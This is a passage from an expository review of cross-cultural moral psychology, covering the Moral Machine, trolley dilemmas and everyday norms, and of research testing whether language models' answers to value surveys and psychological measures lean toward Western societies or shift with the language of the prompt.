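averaged over everything else in the scene. For young against old, the difference was 0.49. When one group is young, the other is old and exactly one survives, that means players spared the young in roughly three cases out of four.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players in nearly every country also spared women more often than men. Players' own age, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to any of the nine preferences, and no group the researchers examined reversed any of them.

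Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 players each, and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other Confucian societies, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule.

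Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster cared less than others about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and physically fit people. The clusters were essentially the same among players who never opened the written description, so the translations probably did not create them.

The clusters are mostly evidence of differences of degree, not of three separate moralities. The researchers exaggerated the contrast by standardizing each preference before grouping countries, so the clusters reflect how far a country is from the average, whatever the size of the original difference. Countries in the Eastern cluster still favor the young, but less strongly.

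Some of those differences are correlated with conditions in a country. Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and players from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more. The more a country's values and beliefs differed from those of the United States in the World Values Survey, which repeatedly surveys national samples in many countries, the more its players' choices tended to differ from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49).

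The players volunteered, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American players to match the US population, the direction and order of nearly all the effects stayed the same. No comparable check exists for the other countries. People in Pakistan who play an internet game that began in English may well have more in common with American players than their neighbors do. If so, the data would understate how much countries differ.

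People also do not necessarily want a widely shared preference enforced as a rule. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving agreed with the players that human life comes before animal life, but it prohibited choosing between victims by age.

### One life for five

The same website offered three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five as a side effect. In Footbridge, he must push a large person in front of the trolley, so the death is the means of saving the five and requires physical force. In Loop, he can divert the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five, and only the body of a worker on that track stops it. The worker's death is again the means of saving the others, but it doesn't require physical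 force, and many people find it hard to decide whether it is intended.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. On average across countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project in 19 countries had found two apparent exceptions to the order of Switch and Loop, but its samples had around 40 people per scenario and the exceptions were not statistically significant.

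Willingness to endorse a sacrifice varied a good deal between countries, especially for Footbridge. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan, as previous studies also found. But the United States ranks near the top of the Western countries, and China and Japan rank near the bottom of the Asian ones, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West. Much of what psychologists know about "the East" comes from too few places, as is also true of research on analytic and holistic thinking.

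Awad and colleagues found that willingness to sacrifice rose with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67 across the 23 countries with data. They propose that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is a greater risk where friends are hard to replace. This explanation remains a conjecture because the evidence that such people seem untrustworthy comes only from Western societies.

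Recruitment was again voluntary, and about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. Still, self-selection alone seems unlikely to have produced the same order in 42 countries. The finding also has some independent support. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) gave dilemmas of this kind to 659 people in Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada. Both Russian and Western participants judged harm less permissible when someone caused it by acting instead of failing to act, used it as a means to an end, or inflicted it through physical contact.

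Researchers have since tested language models on the car dilemmas and the trolley problem. Comparing the models' answers with the human data can show whether a model ranks the cases as people do and whose level of support it matches.

### Tight and loose societies

People face questions of everyday conduct, such as whether to take a phone call on a bus, far more often than dilemmas like the trolley problem. Michele Gelfand and colleagues (2011) compared everyday norms in 33 nations. They call a society tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviation from them, and loose if its norms are weaker and it tolerates more. Their survey, which ran from 2000 to 2003, asked people how appropriate it is to do things such as argue, sing or eat in various places. People in tight societies consider fewer of these combinations acceptable.

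Ratings of behavior alone don't show how people treat offenders, so *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* also asked people in 43 countries to rate responses to norm violations, including confrontation, gossip and ostracism.

A single tightness score doesn't show whether a strict society is strict about everything. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) examines this in more detail using the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The researchers took 12 behaviors and all ten situations from Gelfand's study and added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. Pairing the 15 behaviors with the ten situations, which range from a funeral to a party, gave 150 combinations. Each person rated a random selection of these on a six-point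 scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

Norms varied far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere made similar distinctions between what is acceptable at a party, in a library and in a job interview. They also agreed on why an act was wrong, judging that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies makes no sense. The researchers split the societies into two halves by their moral priorities and compared how often people in each half gave each objection. Across the 150 combinations of act and situation, the correlations between the halves were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

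The societies gave these objections different weight. To explain the pattern, Eriksson and colleagues used a distinction from moral foundations theory between "individualizing" concerns, which protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty), and "binding" concerns, which hold a group together (loyalty, authority and purity). They measured which concerns people put first by asking, for example, whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Ethiopia scored lowest on the resulting scale of individualistic morality, at −1.9, and Sweden highest, at 1.3.

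More individualistic societies were more permissive overall, by 0.28 rating points for each point on that scale. This implies a gap of roughly 0.9 points on the six-point rating scale between the most and least individualistic societies. Individualistic societies were especially tolerant of vulgar behavior but relatively strict about inconsiderate behavior. Someone who moves from Sweden to Ethiopia should therefore expect stricter norms in general, particularly about flirting or cursing, but a smaller change in norms about laughing in a library.

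Norms also change. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies that the researchers compared with Gelfand's data, by an average of 0.56 points. The average rating for listening to music on headphones had risen by 0.48, while the rating for flirting had fallen by 0.34 and had risen in only four societies. Averaged over all behaviors, the change was tiny. The researchers had expected vulgar behavior to become more acceptable as societies grew more individualistic, but the opposite happened. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, and so as a kind of harm.

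### How far to trust the survey of norms

At least 55 percent of the participants were students, and the survey did not record student status for another 21.5 percent. The average age was 27. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which uses the survey to test models' estimates, reports an average student share of 70 percent per society. Some of the figures also come from very few people. The median number of ratings for a combination within a society was 54, but the lowest was one.

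The researchers give two reasons to trust their samples. First, the participants' values agree well with those found in nationally representative surveys, with correlations across societies of 0.73 for acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality and 0.85 for belief in God. This is good evidence that the samples capture real differences between societies, though it concerns values rather than norms for everyday behaviour. Second, averages for students alone correlate at 0.98 with averages for the whole sample. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because students make up most of the sample. It remains largely unknown how older people outside universities, such as a 60-year-old farmer in Ethiopia, judge everyday behaviour like wearing headphones.

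The choice of behaviors also affects how much difference a survey finds. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Pontus Strimling, one of the study's leaders, describes "a deep and widespread commonality" in how people view right and wrong in everyday life. But researchers in this field pick behaviors that anyone can perform almost anywhere. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* includes this in its definition of an everyday behavior. Eight of the global survey's 15 behaviors also appear on an older list, described in the same paper, that researchers drew from students' diaries. Customs that exist in only some places, such as putting money in a decorated envelope for new parents, would not qualify. The survey is therefore well suited to measuring differences of degree but would miss many differences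 in kind.

### The case for moral universals

Several theories predict that societies agree on the basics of morality. According to Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, morality evolved as a set of distinct ways of getting people to cooperate. If so, people everywhere should recognize similar kinds of good conduct, because every society needs cooperation, but they could still differ on whether loyalty to family matters more than fairness to strangers. The theory of dyadic morality instead traces all moral judgment to a universal template of perceived harm. On that view, people who condemn different things disagree mainly about what causes harm.

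The evidence fits theories of this kind fairly well but does not show which is correct. All ten of Barrett's societies treated self-defense as an excuse, and none excused an attacker because he sincerely held different moral beliefs. The trolley cases were ranked in the same order in 42 countries. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, samples from the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil largely agreed on which moral arguments apply to which issues, though people who accept that an argument is relevant can still weigh it very differently.

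Universals are easiest to find in general statements. Every culture prohibits some killing, as Awad and colleagues note, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defense or provocation and about which crimes deserve death. The claim that intentions matter is similarly general. Sperber thought it a truism that people everywhere could take intentions into account but do so in different ways, and on that reading Barrett's results are consistent with universality. But for the man who took the wrong bag, it matters a great deal whether his neighbors accept his particular mistake as an excuse. Societies seem to differ in kind on that question, which is also where Sperber's doubts about the measurements apply most strongly.

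Countries that differ only in degree can also reach opposite verdicts. Average support for pushing the man off the footbridge was 51 percent, so most people would support it in a country slightly above that average and oppose it in one slightly below, even though people in both rank the three trolley cases in the same order. A model that answers the footbridge question yes or no will agree with the majority in only one of the two countries.

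## Value surveys and psychological questionnaires given to models

Researchers can find out which country's majority a model agrees with by giving it questions that people in many countries have already answered. The World Values Survey suits this because it covers religion, trust, family, work and politics, and its national samples provide an average answer for each country. Researchers then look for the countries whose averages are closest to the model's answers. Much of the early evidence that models lean toward WEIRD societies comes from studies like this. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but small changes in how a question is asked can change the result.

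### GPT takes the World Values Survey

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected to claims that language models perform at a "human" level, because the claims didn't specify which humans. The team included Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the acronym WEIRD. They took questions from the seventh round of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and collected answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, and put them to a GPT model through OpenAI's API. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they sampled 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a national sample would give. After cleaning the data, they had 262 items.

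The paper's main text calls the model only "GPT". The newest version it discusses is GPT-4, so the model was GPT-4 or older, which is several generations behind current models.

When the researchers grouped nations by the similarity of their answers, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay. A cluster that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands was the next closest. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest from GPT.

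Their main analysis had two steps. First, they measured each nation's similarity to GPT as the correlation between its people's average answers and GPT's across all the items. Suppose there were only four items, scored from 0 to 10, and GPT's averages were 2, 8, 6 and 4. If people in some country averaged 2, 6, 8 and 4, the correlation would be 0.8, because the same two items scored high in both sets and the other two scored low.

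They then compared each nation's likeness with a published measure of its cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so likeness tended to fall as distance grew. For example, suppose four countries lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 and have likenesses of 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The third country breaks the downward pattern, so the correlation is −0.71 instead of −1. Even the farthest country has a likeness of 0.4, so a negative correlation of this kind doesn't mean that GPT contradicts people in distant countries.

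The −0.70 correlation is less of an independent finding than it seems, because the measure of cultural distance comes from earlier rounds of the World Values Survey. Anything that answers like Americans will resemble a nation less the more that nation's answers differ from Americans'. Atari and colleagues also found that similarity to GPT rose with a nation's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.85), its income per person (0.85) and its internet use (0.69). GPT's answers may have resembled those of rich countries as much as those of Western ones, which would help explain why Uruguay was so close.

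### Nearest to Americans and still an outlier

GPT was also an outlier among the nations, which is consistent with the United States being its nearest neighbor. Suppose the nations are points on a tabletop, with Canada one unit from the United States and Pakistan six units from it, and GPT is four units directly above the United States. GPT is then closer to the United States than to any other nation, and Pakistan is $\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2} \approx 7.2$ units away. But GPT is four times as far from the United States as Canada is. A view from directly overhead would hide that gap, because GPT and the United States would appear at the same point.

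Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to fewer underlying dimensions. GPT was near the WEIRD nations on the two that captured the most variation (34.3 percent together), but it stood apart from all of them on the third and fourth. So finding that GPT is closest to WEIRD countries does not show that it answers like a person from one.

A later experiment on newer models suggests the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) told five models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from each of 15 countries would. With one style of prompt, the models' answers were on average 6 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt optimized on half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.9. Almost any other surveyed country's answers would therefore have been a better estimate of Nigerian opinion, for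 example, than those of a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

### Shampoo, hair and beard

*Which Humans?* also includes two tasks that don't ask about values. In the first, the researchers gave GPT 20 sets of three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, asked which two go together, and repeated the request 1,100 times. Pairing hair with beard groups them by category. The researchers compared GPT's choices with those of 31 human populations and found them closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

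The triad task is a reasonable choice because the difference it shows between Americans and Chinese people has replicated well. The human comparison data are weaker, though. For all but one population, they came from visitors to a psychology website, yourmorals.org. Like the players of the Moral Machine game, these volunteers may make countries look more alike than they are.

The second task adapted the "I am ..." test. GPT had to list ten ways an average person might identify themselves, again 1,100 times. It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies do, and Atari and colleagues concluded that it represents the average person as WEIRD.

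This is the weakest result in the paper. The human participants described themselves, while GPT described somebody else, so the two did not really take the same test. The scoring is also debatable, since the paper counts "I am a football player" as a personal characteristic, while another researcher might count it as a social role. Still, the prompt has one advantage over a survey question, because it does not specify the average person's society and the model has to supply one.

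### The same questions on a map of values

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used only the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. They later extended the study to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and May 2024. They told each model in English that it was an "average human being", reworded that description ten ways for all but the oldest model, averaged the answers, and compared the result with 107 countries and territories.

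All five models were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five leaned toward self-expression, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about as secular as the world average, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were much more secular.

GPT-4o's default answers were close to Finland's. Most people live in places very unlike Finland, so these answers were a poor estimate of what the average person thinks. They also did not come from detailed knowledge of Finland. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a Finn, the distance between its answers and Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, although naming the country improved the match for most other places.

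A more recent study, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), used the same map but placed the answers of a "typical person" in a slightly different location, among the Catholic countries of Europe. Answers given for a named country also varied far less than those of people who live there. A country split over divorce, for example, might appear to have a single opinion about it.

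### Hofstede's survey and the Chinese models

If models get their defaults from the company that builds them, a Chinese model should answer more like people in China. James Luther and Donald Brown tested this in two papers with a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which began as a study of employees at an international company. Its 24 questions yield six scores per country, including individualism, long-term orientation and "power distance", or how far people accept inequality between bosses and subordinates. They measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences across all six scores.

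*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave the survey to eight models and compared their answers with those of people in China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. When no country was named, five models were closest to the United States, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. When told to answer as French people, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

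In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Luther and Brown looked at just the United States and China, and asked in both English and Chinese. These are the distances when the prompt said only that the respondent was an average person:

| Model | English, to US | English, to China | Chinese, to US | Chinese, to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 245.25 | 145.25 | 195.75 |
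| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 222.75 | 98.5 | 213 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 | 136.5 | 186 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 | 182.75 | 89.25 |
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 127.75 | 185.25 | 227.75 |

Both DeepSeek models gave answers closer to the United States' than to China's, even in Chinese, and this held when they were told to answer as a person from China. The only model whose answers came close to China's was GPT-4.1, an American model, when asked in Chinese.

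These distances deserve some suspicion because Hofstede's formulas include a constant that each research team must choose. Luther and Brown chose constants that center the models' scores on 50. DeepSeek-V3 scored 32.5 on power distance, which is 7.5 points from the American score of 40 and 47.5 from the Chinese score of 80. If the constant were 20 points higher, those gaps would be 12.5 and 27.5. The constants depend on which models are tested, so every distance does too. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 was 155 points from the United States in one paper and 108 in the other.

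Answers near the middle of the scale also put a model closer to the United States than to China. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that on this survey models' scores for all countries cluster near the middle of nearly every scale. A respondent who scored exactly 50 on all six dimensions would be 109 points from the United States and 159 from China, because China's scores are more extreme. This effect can't explain a gap as large as DeepSeek-V3's, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

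Comparisons between two models are safer, since the constants cancel out. The United States and China differ most on four of the six dimensions. In English, DeepSeek-V3 leaned less toward China than GPT-5 did on three of those four, while DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned more toward China than GPT-5 did on three of them. These results show no consistent sign that a model from a Chinese company gives answers closer to China's.

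### Asking in Chinese or asking for a Chinese answer

A much larger study avoids the problem with constants by using correlations. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 questions from the Hofstede and World Values surveys to ten models from the United States, France and China. They asked the questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country, and had native speakers check the translations. They wanted to know whether the language of the question affects the answers more than an instruction to answer as a person from a particular country.

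For each question, they checked whether the models' answers rose and fell from country to country as people's answers do. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. The averages for the three kinds of prompt were:

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, answering as a person from the country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
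| English, answering as a person from the country | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language changed the models' answers about as much as naming a culture did, but mostly in directions unrelated to how people in those countries differ. Naming a country and also using its language made the answers match those of its people less well than naming the country alone. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, had already found that a model answers fairly consistently within one language but differently in another. Those differences evidently can't be taken for differences between cultures.

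Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the models' overall answer profiles with each country's, using 23 World Values Survey questions on which answers varied enough. When the prompts were in English and named no country, the models' answers correlated at 0.82 with Americans' answers, 0.81 with Germans' and 0.24 with Chinese people's. Switching to Chinese raised the correlation with Chinese people's answers to 0.38, but the correlation with Germans' was still 0.81. Answers in Hindi correlated much more strongly with Americans' answers (0.70) than with Indians' (0.25).

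The models' answers were most like those of people in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Japan's inclusion is evidence against a purely Western default. People in these four countries also answer the questions similarly, so a model that resembles one group will almost certainly resemble the others.

The models were neutral on most topics and liberal on a few, such as homosexuality. People's answers differed more between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable than on any other question in the study. The models' answers hardly varied when only the language changed, and they rated homosexuality as highly justifiable nearly everywhere.

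The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen followed the same pattern as the others. Together with Luther and Brown's results, this is fairly good evidence that Chinese-built models of 2024 and 2025 did not show distinctively Chinese values on general questionnaires. Politics may be different, since *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites a 2024 study by Buyl and others that found Western models align more with traditionally Western values than Chinese models do. The company's choices therefore seem to matter for some topics.

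### Reversing the order of the options

The main objection to all these studies is that models may not have stable answers. Khan and colleagues tested this by changing features of a question that shouldn't affect the answer. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" and then in reverse, and they asked for either the option's number or its full text.

On a scale from 0 to 1, countries' answers typically differed by 0.114 (one standard deviation), or about a third of a step on a four-point question. Trivial changes to how the questions were presented often moved the models' answers by more than this. Two researchers who list the same options in opposite orders could therefore place the same model near different countries.

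Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, which averages out the randomness in a model's choice of words. But if the order of the options tilts every answer the same way, the average will be tilted too. Tao and colleagues did better by varying how they described the respondent, but they didn't test the order of the options.

Khan and colleagues also showed that a single answer option can greatly change the results. Earlier research had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a four-point scale that forced a preference, and they also got unequal values. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. It would be a mistake to treat either result as the model's real opinion, because both depend on the answer options.

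In the same paper, Khan and colleagues warn against generalizing from a few questions. When they grouped countries using only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six barely better than chance, both for people's answers and for models'. So a model that matches Americans on individualism may have little else in common with them.

Results for GPT-4 can diverge widely. Tao and colleagues found it near Australia and New Zealand. One of Luther and Brown's papers found it nearest to Iran, and the other found it closer to China than to the United States. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used Hofstede's dimensions, likewise found that GPT-4 adapted well to Chinese settings and had trouble with American ones. Claims that a particular model "is" Finnish, American or Iranian, and rankings of models by their distance from one country,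 should therefore carry very little weight.

The broader lean toward rich, mostly Western countries holds up better. Random instability would weaken a correlation like the one in *Which Humans?*, not produce it. A tendency to choose the first option could produce it only if that option happened to match American opinion on a large share of the 262 items. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found much the same lean with different models, wordings and languages. The studies share survey data and many models, so they are not fully independent. But Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers set their plans in advance and try to disprove their own findings.

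### What a stated value reveals about a tacit assumption

Even a stable answer would be indirect evidence about common sense, because a survey states what a tacit assumption leaves unsaid. People almost everywhere say that family is very important, and the models in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study gave the same answer. But two models that both give family the top rating could respond differently to a 25-year-old who asks whether to accept a job abroad. One might compare salaries and career prospects, while the other might first ask what the parents think.

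The World Values Survey also records people's own opinions, whereas common sense requires that people expect others to agree. A country's average rating for abortion may fall in the middle because half of the population strongly approves and half strongly disapproves, so nobody there can assume that others share their view. A model that reproduces this average has not picked up an assumption that people in the country share.

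Another problem is what these studies count as a default. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté gave no instruction about whose view to take, models switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. Asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure time. The researchers left those answers out of their main analysis, but they note that most earlier studies had also asked their questions without such an instruction. Tao and colleagues, like Luther and Brown, avoided the problem by telling the model to be an average person, which users asking for advice about a job seldom do.

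A stated value can still be a useful clue. If a model rates divorce as highly justifiable in every language, it would be surprising if its advice to unhappy couples reflected an assumption that divorce is shameful. Researchers still have to check the advice, because, as Tao and colleagues point out, people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with their behavior, but nobody can assume the same of models. The triad task comes closer to measuring a tacit assumption, because the model has to group things by some rule without being asked which rule it favors.

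Khan and colleagues tried another indirect approach. They had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which applicant they would prefer. Employers use models for similar tasks, but the preferences were again unstable. Telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager changed the ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions, and asking for reasons before the rating also changed them on three. Even a stable preference would be hard to interpret, because a letter rewritten to sound short-term in outlook may simply be a worse letter. Separating cultural preference from a judgment of quality would require recruiters in several countries to rate the same letters.

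## Experiments on causal explanation and grouping in English and Chinese

Models' survey answers change with the language of the question, but mostly in ways unrelated to how people in different countries differ. Explanations of behavior provide a clearer test because studies have repeatedly found that Americans give character more weight relative to circumstances than people in China do. If a model learned that difference along with the two languages, two users who described the same rude colleague, one in English and one in Chinese, could get different explanations of his rudeness without knowing it. Three teams have looked for such an effect and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they asked and scored their questions differently.

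### Two models in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found the effect by giving the same psychological measures in English and Chinese to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, they ran each measure 100 times per language and reset the model between runs so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

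Four of the seven measures concerned social orientation, meaning whether someone puts the self or the group first. Three were questionnaires with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. The fourth showed pairs of circles, ranging from completely separate to almost completely overlapping, and the model picked the pair that best represented a person's relationship with relatives or colleagues. Both models leaned more toward the group in Chinese than in English, and chose circles that overlapped more.

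The other three measures concerned thinking style:

- The models read short stories about someone's behavior and rated how far it came from personality and how far from the environment. They gave the situation more weight in Chinese and personality more weight in English.
- They judged arguments that are logically valid but have absurd conclusions. One started from the premises that all things made of plants are healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, and concluded that cigarettes are healthy. The models rejected such arguments more often in Chinese.
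- They estimated the chance of future changes, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults. Their estimates were higher in Chinese.

The second of these results could have a more ordinary explanation. Rejecting a valid argument is also a reasoning error, and a model may make more errors in the language it handles less well. That could account for GPT-4's answers, but it is less convincing for ERNIE, which comes from a Chinese company and showed the same pattern.

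Lu and colleagues also tested GPT's advice by asking it for the best slogan for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. In English, it favored "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." In Chinese, it favored "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." Of all their tests, this one came closest to what people actually use chatbots for. But anyone who asks for a slogan in Chinese is probably selling to Chinese speakers, and a human copywriter would take that into account too. GPT may therefore have used the language as evidence about the customers, which is often what the user would want.

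Finally, the researchers kept the questions in English but added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more group-minded and holistic, much like the models' answers in Chinese. A model evidently doesn't need a Chinese prompt to produce such answers, which matters for interpreting the main attempt to replicate the study.

### What a "medium to large" effect means for a model

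Zhang and Lu told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioral science. Those standards usually refer to a measure called Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{Chinese}} - \bar{x}_{\text{English}}}{s}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In an experiment on people, $s$ reflects how much people differ from each other. When researchers put the same question to one model 100 times, $s$ reflects only how much its answers vary between runs, which may be very little. Suppose the average rating is 4.0 in English and 4.3 in Chinese. If $s$ is 1.2 points among people, $d$ is 0.25. If $s$ is 0.3 points across a model's repeated answers, the same shift gives a $d$ of 1. A large $d$ for a model can therefore reflect a change too small to notice in conversation.

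This problem could be serious here because the original study used a temperature of zero, as Sun and Wang (2025) report in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, so 100 runs of one question should be nearly identical. Repeating a question gives almost no evidence of how the model would answer a new one.

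The number of different questions matters more, and it was small. Sun and Wang counted 12 stories in the attribution task and only four items in some of the other tasks. With so few items, chance differences in how two or three were translated could look like a difference between cultures.

### Eight newer models and a different test

Sun and Wang tried to repeat the study on a larger scale. They tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3), all in both languages. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four main experiments, based on the published examples and the older psychology literature.

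Sun and Wang found no overall effect of language in any of the four. Attribution ratings were 0.023 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, and predictions about relationships were 0.004 points lower. No model reliably changed its judgments of logical arguments. They concluded that the earlier "cultural tendencies" were artifacts of particular models and tasks.

Their larger pool of questions is a real improvement. They also published their prompts, data and code, so anyone can check their results. But the design of the attribution experiment makes it a poor test of whether language changes a model's defaults.

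The main problem with Sun and Wang's experiment is that they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones. If that finding is right, the instruction would have removed most of the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Their null result is therefore roughly what we would expect whether or not language matters when the prompt doesn't name a society.

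Their sample prompt causes a related problem by telling the model not to assume unstated details, such as cultural background, and to choose the neutral rating of 4 when the scenario contains too little evidence. But tacit assumptions show only when a reader goes beyond the text, so a model that follows these instructions well will look culturally neutral.

The scoring could also have hidden a difference between the languages. For each story, the models rated four statements about personal traits and outside pressures, and Sun and Wang report one average across all the ratings. They do not mention reversing the scores for either kind of statement. Suppose a model rated two statements about personal traits at 5 and two about outside pressures at 3 in English, but rated all four at 4 in Chinese. Its average would be 4 in both languages, even though it favored personal traits only in English.

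Two other changes are harder to evaluate. Sun and Wang required a short written reason for every rating, which Lu and colleagues had not done, and this may have made the models answer more carefully or just differently. They also replaced the questionnaires about self and group with scenarios, such as two people in a disagreement, and asked how likely the relationship was to improve. Half of the scenarios added that people often grow and change. This addition had a large effect, but the question is about change rather than whether the group comes first, so the experiment is barely relevant to the original finding. The temperature setting cannot explain the disagreement, since both teams apparently set it to zero.

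The average across eight models also hides differences between them. In the attribution experiment, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, GPT-4.1's and ERNIE's were each about 0.18 lower, and the other five models' hardly changed. The scoring makes it impossible to tell whether Qwen gave more weight to character or to circumstances in Chinese, but the size of the change counts against the idea that language made no difference to models of that generation.

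Sun and Wang also raise an objection that doesn't depend on their own experiments. Most of the original measures come from published psychology, so the models' training data may have included them, together with descriptions of how Chinese and American people answer. This would help explain why the models in Lu and colleagues' study shifted in the predicted direction on every measure, which is suspicious because people who score as holistic on one measure often don't on another. A model that had learned the textbook account of East and West would be more consistent than the people that account describes. Sun and Wang acknowledge, though, that only the attribution task used unpublished material, so this objection applies least to the result on causal explanation.

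### One colleague who is always late

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, used a simpler design that did not tell the models to answer as a Chinese person. They tested an American model, GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, ERNIE 4.5, in both languages, with 100 runs for each of the four combinations. They set the temperature to 1, which lets answers vary naturally. Kaiping Peng, one of the senior researchers, had helped run the original fish experiments in 1994.

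For causal explanation, the models read about a team with an important project and a member who keeps arriving late, then rated ten possible reasons from 1 to 7. Hu and colleagues averaged the ratings for reasons about the individual and reasons about the group separately, which avoids the scoring problem in Sun and Wang's experiment. In other tasks, the models grouped items such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, and described an underwater scene with three large fish in front. Two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0, drew landscapes.

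| Measure, averaged over both models | English | Chinese | Compared with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual causes of lateness | 4.74 | 4.68 | Same direction |
| Collective causes of lateness | 2.93 | 3.05 | Same direction |
| Relational minus categorical groupings | 7.04 | 7.10 | No reliable difference |
| Background objects in a scene description | 10.90 | 10.06 | Opposite |
| Extra objects in a drawn landscape | 8.91 | 10.71 | Same direction |

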